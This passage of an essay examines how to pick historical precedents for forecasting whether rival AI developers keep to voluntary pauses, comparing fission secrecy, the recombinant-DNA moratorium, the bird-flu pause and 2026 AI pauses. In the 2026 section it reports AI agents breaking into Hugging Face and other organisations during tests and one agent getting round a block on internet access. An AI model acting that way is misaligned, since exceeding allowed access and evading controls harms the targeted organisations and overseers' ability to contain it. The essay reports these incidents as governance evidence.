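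| Strictness of the rules | Actors | Anderson-Samways and colleagues | One study of American pollution control |
| Resources needed and physical assets | Technology | Vermeer | Fits his four cases, but he took it from them |
| How the technology or the control works | Technology or policy | Qadri and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | None |
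| Variety | The set of cases | Vermeer, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Chatham House | Not applicable |

Severity is the most common criterion. The 43 works on nuclear history that Hatz reviewed also emphasize it, and they usually justify the comparison with AI by the scale of possible harm, the technology's strategic importance and its mix of civilian and military uses. These criteria all describe the technology or the risk, but historians often point to the actors when they explain why a particular attempt at governance succeeded or failed. For example, the United States supported the ozone treaty because it stood to gain, and the controls on encryption lost support once companies felt excluded. Severity may recur because it is easier to judge how dangerous AI might be than what governments and companies will want in ten years.

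The evidence in the last column is limited. The pollution study that Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite found that heavily regulated American facilities did more to prevent pollution than lightly regulated ones. This supports a link between strict rules and safer practice in one field, but it doesn't show that strictly regulated fields are better guides to AI than others.

Researchers could test the criteria on a technology whose history is already known. They could take the internet as it stood in 1990, score older technologies such as radio and the telephone for their resemblance to it, and write down what each would have led people to expect of the internet. If the criteria work, forecasts based on the high-scoring technologies should be more accurate than those based on the low-scoring ones. One success might be luck, so they would need to repeat the test for genetic engineering, drones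 and other technologies. They would also have to set the criteria and weights beforehand.

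## How to choose a set of cases, worked through on voluntary pauses

Nobody has shown that the published criteria select cases that predict anything. Experiments by psychologists and forecasting researchers have studied how people reason from cases. None tested forecasts about AI governance, so they can't validate a procedure for it, but they reveal some errors that a procedure should guard against.

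### Irrelevant resemblances

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which a hostile state threatened a small democracy, and asked how the United States should respond. The students read versions that differed in irrelevant details. In one, refugees escaped in railway boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees escaped in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the US Secretary of State during most of the Vietnam War. Students whose version recalled the Second World War recommended stronger intervention than those whose version recalled Vietnam. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings of how much the crisis resembled each war, so the details seem to have influenced them without their noticing.

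In two further experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players. Although judging players was part of their work, they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

Later experiments with real events found a weaker effect. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, told some participants that the Allies had helped cause the Second World War by treating Germany too harshly at Versailles in 1919, and others that they had done so by being too soft at Munich in 1938. Participants then read that the United States had taken either a hard or a conciliatory line in nuclear talks with Iran, and estimated how Iran would behave. If the historical lesson influenced their estimates, they should have been more pessimistic when American policy repeated the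 supposed mistake. In the first study, with 132 students, they were, by about 12 points on a scale from −100 to 100. In a replication with 392 British adults, the averages were almost identical, at 14.4 when the policy repeated the mistake and 14.2 when it didn't.

The effect was tiny across all four of their studies. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had read the matching lesson would be gloomier about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Among people who knew little about the current situation, it was about 57 times in 100. A vivid precedent therefore probably sways newcomers to AI policy more easily than it sways specialists.

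Analogies also win support for policies. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024) reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. When a president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy, belief that he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than when he gave no analogy. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked about as well. An audience's approval is therefore not evidence that a precedent fits.

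### One analogy or several

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether a fixed procedure for using analogies improves predictions. They wrote disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two states over a dam. Experts chose the likely outcome from a short list. Some used their unaided judgment. Others first wrote down similar conflicts, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which outcome on the list was closest to how that conflict ended. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one.

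| Basis of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who recalled only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who recalled two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Green and Armstrong also report in their 2004 working paper that experts sometimes made forecasts that contradicted their own analogies. Of these 22 forecasts, 25 per cent were correct, whereas 45 per cent would have been correct if the experts had followed their analogies.

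The experiment has serious limits. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random. They also counted 44 forecasts as unaided judgment because the experts had tried to think of an analogy and failed, so the structured group may have contained people who knew more about such conflicts. Greater knowledge may also explain why experts with two analogies did better than those with one. The dam dispute and a strike by professional athletes account for about three-quarters of the improvement. Without those two conflicts, the average gain falls from 14 percentage points to about 5.

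Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, compared forecasts based on a few familiar analogies with forecasts based on a larger reference class. In private equity, the larger class produced better forecasts. Using a larger class is meant to correct what McKinsey Quarterly calls the "inside view", a detailed story about the project at hand that leaves out how similar projects turned out.

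Their second study predicted film revenues by weighting earlier films for similarity. Dan Lovallo explains in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that people compared each new film with 40 others, using little more than a poster and a short description. Suppose three earlier films earned $100 million, $40 million and $10 million, and score 8, 4 and 4 for similarity. The weighted forecast is

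(8 × 100 + 4 × 40 + 4 × 10) / 16 = $62.5 million,

compared with $100 million from the closest film alone and $50 million from a plain average. The method produced better forecasts than regression, the standard statistical technique for such predictions.

Green and Armstrong got the opposite result when they pooled analogies. Four ways of combining all 210 gave 39 to 40 per cent accuracy, which was worse than using each expert's closest analogy. The results may differ because films all have revenues in dollars and a studio can find dozens of comparable ones, whereas the conflicts were few and their outcomes were hard to match. AI governance is more like the conflicts, so anyone choosing precedents for it should look at several cases but has little reason to trust an average of them.

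### The claim and the mechanism

The example question is whether competing AI developers will keep to a voluntary pause. A *pause* here is a decision by developers to stop or withhold a defined part of their own work, for a limited time or until some condition is met. Developers *keep to* a pause if those who joined it don't resume that work early.

The wording of the description affects which cases come to mind. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". Anyone asked for analogies to an "alarm" will tend to think of false alarms. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach, but in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013) he called the execution "disturbingly flawed". Asking about "reckless AI companies" or "pause activists" would similarly suggest an answer to the question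 about pauses. Green and Armstrong's own instructions recommend that experts with opposing biases help to write the description.

Of the four uses of a list, the question mainly calls for an argument about cause, namely what makes developers keep to a pause.

Gilovich's experiment is a reason to write the proposed mechanism down before reading about cases, since a famous name or a familiar setting may otherwise do the choosing. A simple version compares two losses. Let *c* be what a developer loses by stopping even if its rivals stop too, *L* what it loses in addition if a rival carries on, and *p* the chance that one does. Let *h* be the harm it would expect from breaking the pause, for example through an accident, a lawsuit or the loss of funding. It has reason to keep to the pause as long as

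*h* > *c* + *pL*.

Suppose *h* is $4 billion, *c* is $1 billion and *L* is $10 billion. The developer should keep to the pause only if it thinks the chance that a rival carries on is below 30 per cent. If a government doubles *h* by threatening to withdraw contracts, the threshold rises to 70 per cent. Halving the length of the pause has the same effect if it halves *c* and *L* and leaves *h* unchanged.

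Developers also act from conscience and misjudge their rivals, but the formula still shows what to look for in each case: how much ground those who paused lost, whether rivals continued and could do so undetected, and whether anyone could punish a breach.

### A frame that admits failures

People easily overlook failed projects that they know about. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a small team on a new school curriculum. The team's members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months, but the project took eight years. After they had made their predictions, Kahneman asked an experienced colleague about similar teams. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The colleague had known this when he made his own prediction.

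A search for "successful moratoriums" would make the same mistake, because it would leave out pauses that collapsed, which the comparison needs as negative cases. A better rule includes any episode between 1930 and October 2026 in which people developing a technology stopped or withheld part of their work out of concern about harm to others, no law required it, and at least one other group could have carried on. A pause qualifies regardless of how it ended.

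More than four episodes fit this rule, and a full study would search scientific journals and company announcements for the rest. The four below differ in useful ways. One pause broke down because a rival refused to join, two held among scientists who relied on public money, and in the fourth case, companies with billions of dollars at stake stopped separately.

### Four pauses

*Fission results, 1939–40.* In January 1939 two German chemists published evidence that uranium nuclei can split. If each split released enough neutrons to cause others, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Szilard, then in New York, feared that Germany would build one. He asked the physicists Enrico Fermi, also in New York, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, to keep their neutron measurements private. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team published in March and refused to stop. The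 physicists in New York then released their own papers. In April the French team published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split, more than enough for a chain reaction, and German physicists alerted their government that month.

The second attempt, in 1940, went better. American physicists persuaded journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back sensitive ones. By then Europe was at war, and Joliot-Curie's group had stopped publishing too. Some historians think this secrecy slowed Germany, whose scientists wrongly rejected graphite as a reactor material while Fermi's favourable results remained unpublished. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

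The case is only a partial match because the physicists withheld results but never stopped the research. They lost some credit for discoveries by keeping them secret, whereas AI developers who stop training lose progress. The first attempt still fits the mechanism because a rival could keep publishing, gained recognition by doing so, and could not be punished for it.

*Recombinant DNA, 1974–75.* In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. One could have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other involved genes from viruses, including some that cause tumours in animals. As far as anyone knows, rival laboratories complied. The pause ended seven months later at the Asilomar conference, where participants agreed on restrictions.

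Most of these laboratories depended on public grants, so a researcher who openly defied the pause risked losing their income. The pause was also short and left most of the field free to continue. Competition soon became fiercer. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing one at Harvard to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Using the uncertified carrier broke the rules that followed the pause, not the pause itself, but it suggests that scientists complied in 1974 partly because they had little to lose by waiting.

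*Bird flu, 2012.* Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, 39 leading influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments in January 2012. The pause lasted until January 2013, when they ended it for countries that had decided on safety conditions. Researchers with American funding still had to wait for new rules from the US government. No signatory is known to have broken the pause.

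The mechanism fits well. Few laboratories could do the work, most of the main ones had agreed to pause, and the US government paid for much of the research. Fouchier and Kawaoka, the two leading competitors, also gave up less than the word "pause" suggests, because they had already finished the experiments that caused the outcry and were able to publish them during the pause.

*OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026.* In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the formula's terms, Anthropic had decided that *L* was too large.

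Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused training for its next products for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks.

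OpenAI went further in September. It stopped its other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got round a block on internet access on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), but the Associated Press linked it to incidents during the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

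Rival developers did not wait. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, according to Reuters's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and Google presented its own on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The companies made their decisions separately, so no developer could break a promise to another by carrying on.

| Case | Who paused | What rivals did | How it ended | Match with a pause in AI development |
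|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results | Szilard and Fermi in 1939, most American physicists in 1940 | The French refused in 1939, then stopped publishing once war began | The first attempt collapsed within months; wartime secrecy replaced the second | Partial: research continued |
| Recombinant DNA | Gene-splicing laboratories worldwide | Complied, as far as anyone knows | Restrictions replaced it after seven months | Weak on money at stake, good on rivalry |
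| Bird flu | 39 leading researchers | Most of the main ones had joined | Lifted after a year, later for American-funded work | Weak on money at stake |
| AI in 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Continued to release models | The summer pauses ended after weeks; September's is too recent to judge | Close, but nobody made an agreement |

### Likenesses and differences

The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught officials how to use history, and set out their method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advise officials to start with the present situation and separate what is known, what is unclear and what people merely presume. Officials should do this before they list how each past case that comes to mind resembles the present and how it differs. The lists can be short, since they are meant to slow people down before they accept a comparison.

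One of their examples is President Truman's response to the invasion of South Korea in 1950. Truman told Congress that the lesson of the 1930s was that "aggression must be met firmly", as Ghilani and colleagues recount. A column of differences might have begun by noting that Korea had been a single country until 1945. This might have made officials think harder about what they wanted to achieve there, though it wouldn't have shown that Truman was wrong to intervene.

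For the recombinant-DNA moratorium, the case that supporters of an AI pause cite most readily, the two columns might read as follows.

| Likenesses to a joint AI pause | Differences from it |
|---|---|
| Some of the people doing the work raised the alarm | Public agencies paid for most of the work and could withdraw their money |
| The worst harms were hypothetical | Hardly any company yet sold products based on it |
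| A small number of groups led the field | The pause covered two kinds of experiment, not the main line of work |
| | Scientists published their methods, so a breach would probably have come out |

All three likenesses help explain why people *start* a pause, but the question here is whether they *keep* to it, which all four differences affect. In 1974, public funding raised *h*, the absence of products and the narrow scope lowered *c* and *L*, and publication made it hard for a rival to carry on unseen. These differences are critical by the test for transfer. The moratorium supports a forecast about AI only if something else has the same effects, such as a government that can cut off a company's contracts and inspectors who can see its data centres.

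Anyone who dislikes a precedent can add another difference to the second column. The written mechanism limits this, because a difference counts only if it changes one of the quantities in the formula.

### The case that does most damage

The first three cases suggest that developers keep to a pause if they give up little by doing so, or if nearly all their rivals join and someone can punish a breach. OpenAI's September pause does not fit this pattern. It covered a large part of the company's most valuable work, no rival joined it, and no law required it.

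It is better to ask which assumption failed than to call the episode maintenance instead of a pause. Lakatos called that move monster-barring, which means redefining a term to exclude a counterexample. In the mechanism, *h* is a punishment from outside, but OpenAI had just learned that it couldn't control its own agents. Another break-in would have harmed the company directly, and it already faced a Senate investigation over the first one (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The expected harm of carrying on may have been greater than the harm of falling behind Google and Anthropic.

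The answer therefore needs to include a second way a pause can happen. A developer will stop even if its rivals continue when an incident of its own makes continuing more dangerous or expensive for itself than waiting. This narrow condition excludes a developer whose models have caused no trouble but might endanger the world in a few years, because most of that danger would fall on other people and would remain if a rival went ahead.

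The evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic kept to their pauses comes mainly from the companies themselves, and outsiders have few means of checking what a company trains. September's pause also hasn't ended yet. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine based on a single comparison with Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to prove it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil. A pause that has held for two weeks is similarly weak evidence about one meant to last six months.

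Neustadt and May recommend asking what new information would change your mind, a question that Russell Alexander, a public-health professor, raised in 1976. Early that year, an influenza virus resembling the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at an American army base, and officials with 1918 in mind proposed vaccinating the whole country. Alexander asked what would make them reconsider, and nobody gave him a proper answer. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after vaccinating more than 40 million people, some of whom developed a rare paralysis. For AI pauses, one answer to Alexander's question would be OpenAI resuming early because a rival had pulled ahead, which would count against the second route. Another would be a competitor stopping in sympathy, without an incident of its own, which would show that the first route is too pessimistic.

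### Exclusions, and when to stop

The compiler should also record which cases she leaves out and why. Three exclusions matter most for this question.

| Excluded case | Reason | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI models more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading developer stopped, so there was no pause to keep to | Evidence that developers may never begin |
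| Calls since 2015 to hold off from creating gene-edited babies | Many countries already had laws against it | A scientist who went ahead in secret |
| The nuclear-test moratorium of 1958–61 | Governments decided on it, not developers | A pause on important work between bitter rivals that lasted almost three years |

The first exclusion limits the forecast to whether developers will keep to a pause, not whether they will agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company a few months later. To estimate the chance that developers will both agree to a pause and keep to it, one would have to count every serious proposal, even the many that nobody took up.

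The search can stop once new cases that could change the answer no longer do. The amended answer includes predictions about companies, so two commercial cases can test it, whereas another pause among grant-funded biologists could not. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise then stopped driverless trips in other states too, although its rival Waymo carried on. This fits the second route, since Cruise stopped after an accident of its own. In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its facial-recognition software and later extended it indefinitely, while smaller firms kept selling such software. Police sales were a tiny part of Amazon's business, so this fits the claim that developers keep to pauses that cost them little money.

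Green and Armstrong's results offer some support for ending the search for cases fairly soon. Experts with one analogy reduced the error by 15 per cent compared with chance, those with two or more by 39 per cent, and those with three or more by 42 per cent. Most of the gain came with the second analogy. But the group with two or more includes the group with three or more, and an expert who recalls three cases unprompted differs from a researcher who goes looking for a third. Two added cases that fit therefore justify only a provisional answer.

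### The answer, and what could overturn it

Competing AI developers will probably keep to a pause of a few weeks on a defined part of their work, and one may stop for longer on its own after a serious incident. A joint pause of several months on their main training is much less likely to last unless each can check that the others have stopped and someone can penalize a breach. The forecast about the longer joint pause is weaker because it relies on a single clear breakdown, in 1939, and on differences between AI and biology. None of the four cases is a failed agreement between companies.

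Developers had neither safeguard in early October 2026. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but it is voluntary.

The nuclear-test moratorium is the excluded case most likely to overturn the answer. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty or an enforcer. They held back even after France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960, and the moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. If rivals that distrustful could give up important work for nearly three years, a joint AI pause might not need an enforcer. Excluding the case because governments were in charge will also be harder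 to defend if governments take over decisions about frontier AI.

How much this case weakens the answer depends on why the moratorium held. All three countries had carried out many tests in 1958, and their scientists had months of results to study, so they may have lost little by stopping at first, as was true of Fouchier and Kawaoka. Large explosions in the atmosphere were also hard to hide. If the documents show that leaders kept to the moratorium for these reasons, the case fits the mechanism and the answer still holds, but it should give more weight to detection and less to punishment. If they show that the governments expected the moratorium to put them at a disadvantage and kept to it anyway, the forecast about a joint pause is too pessimistic.
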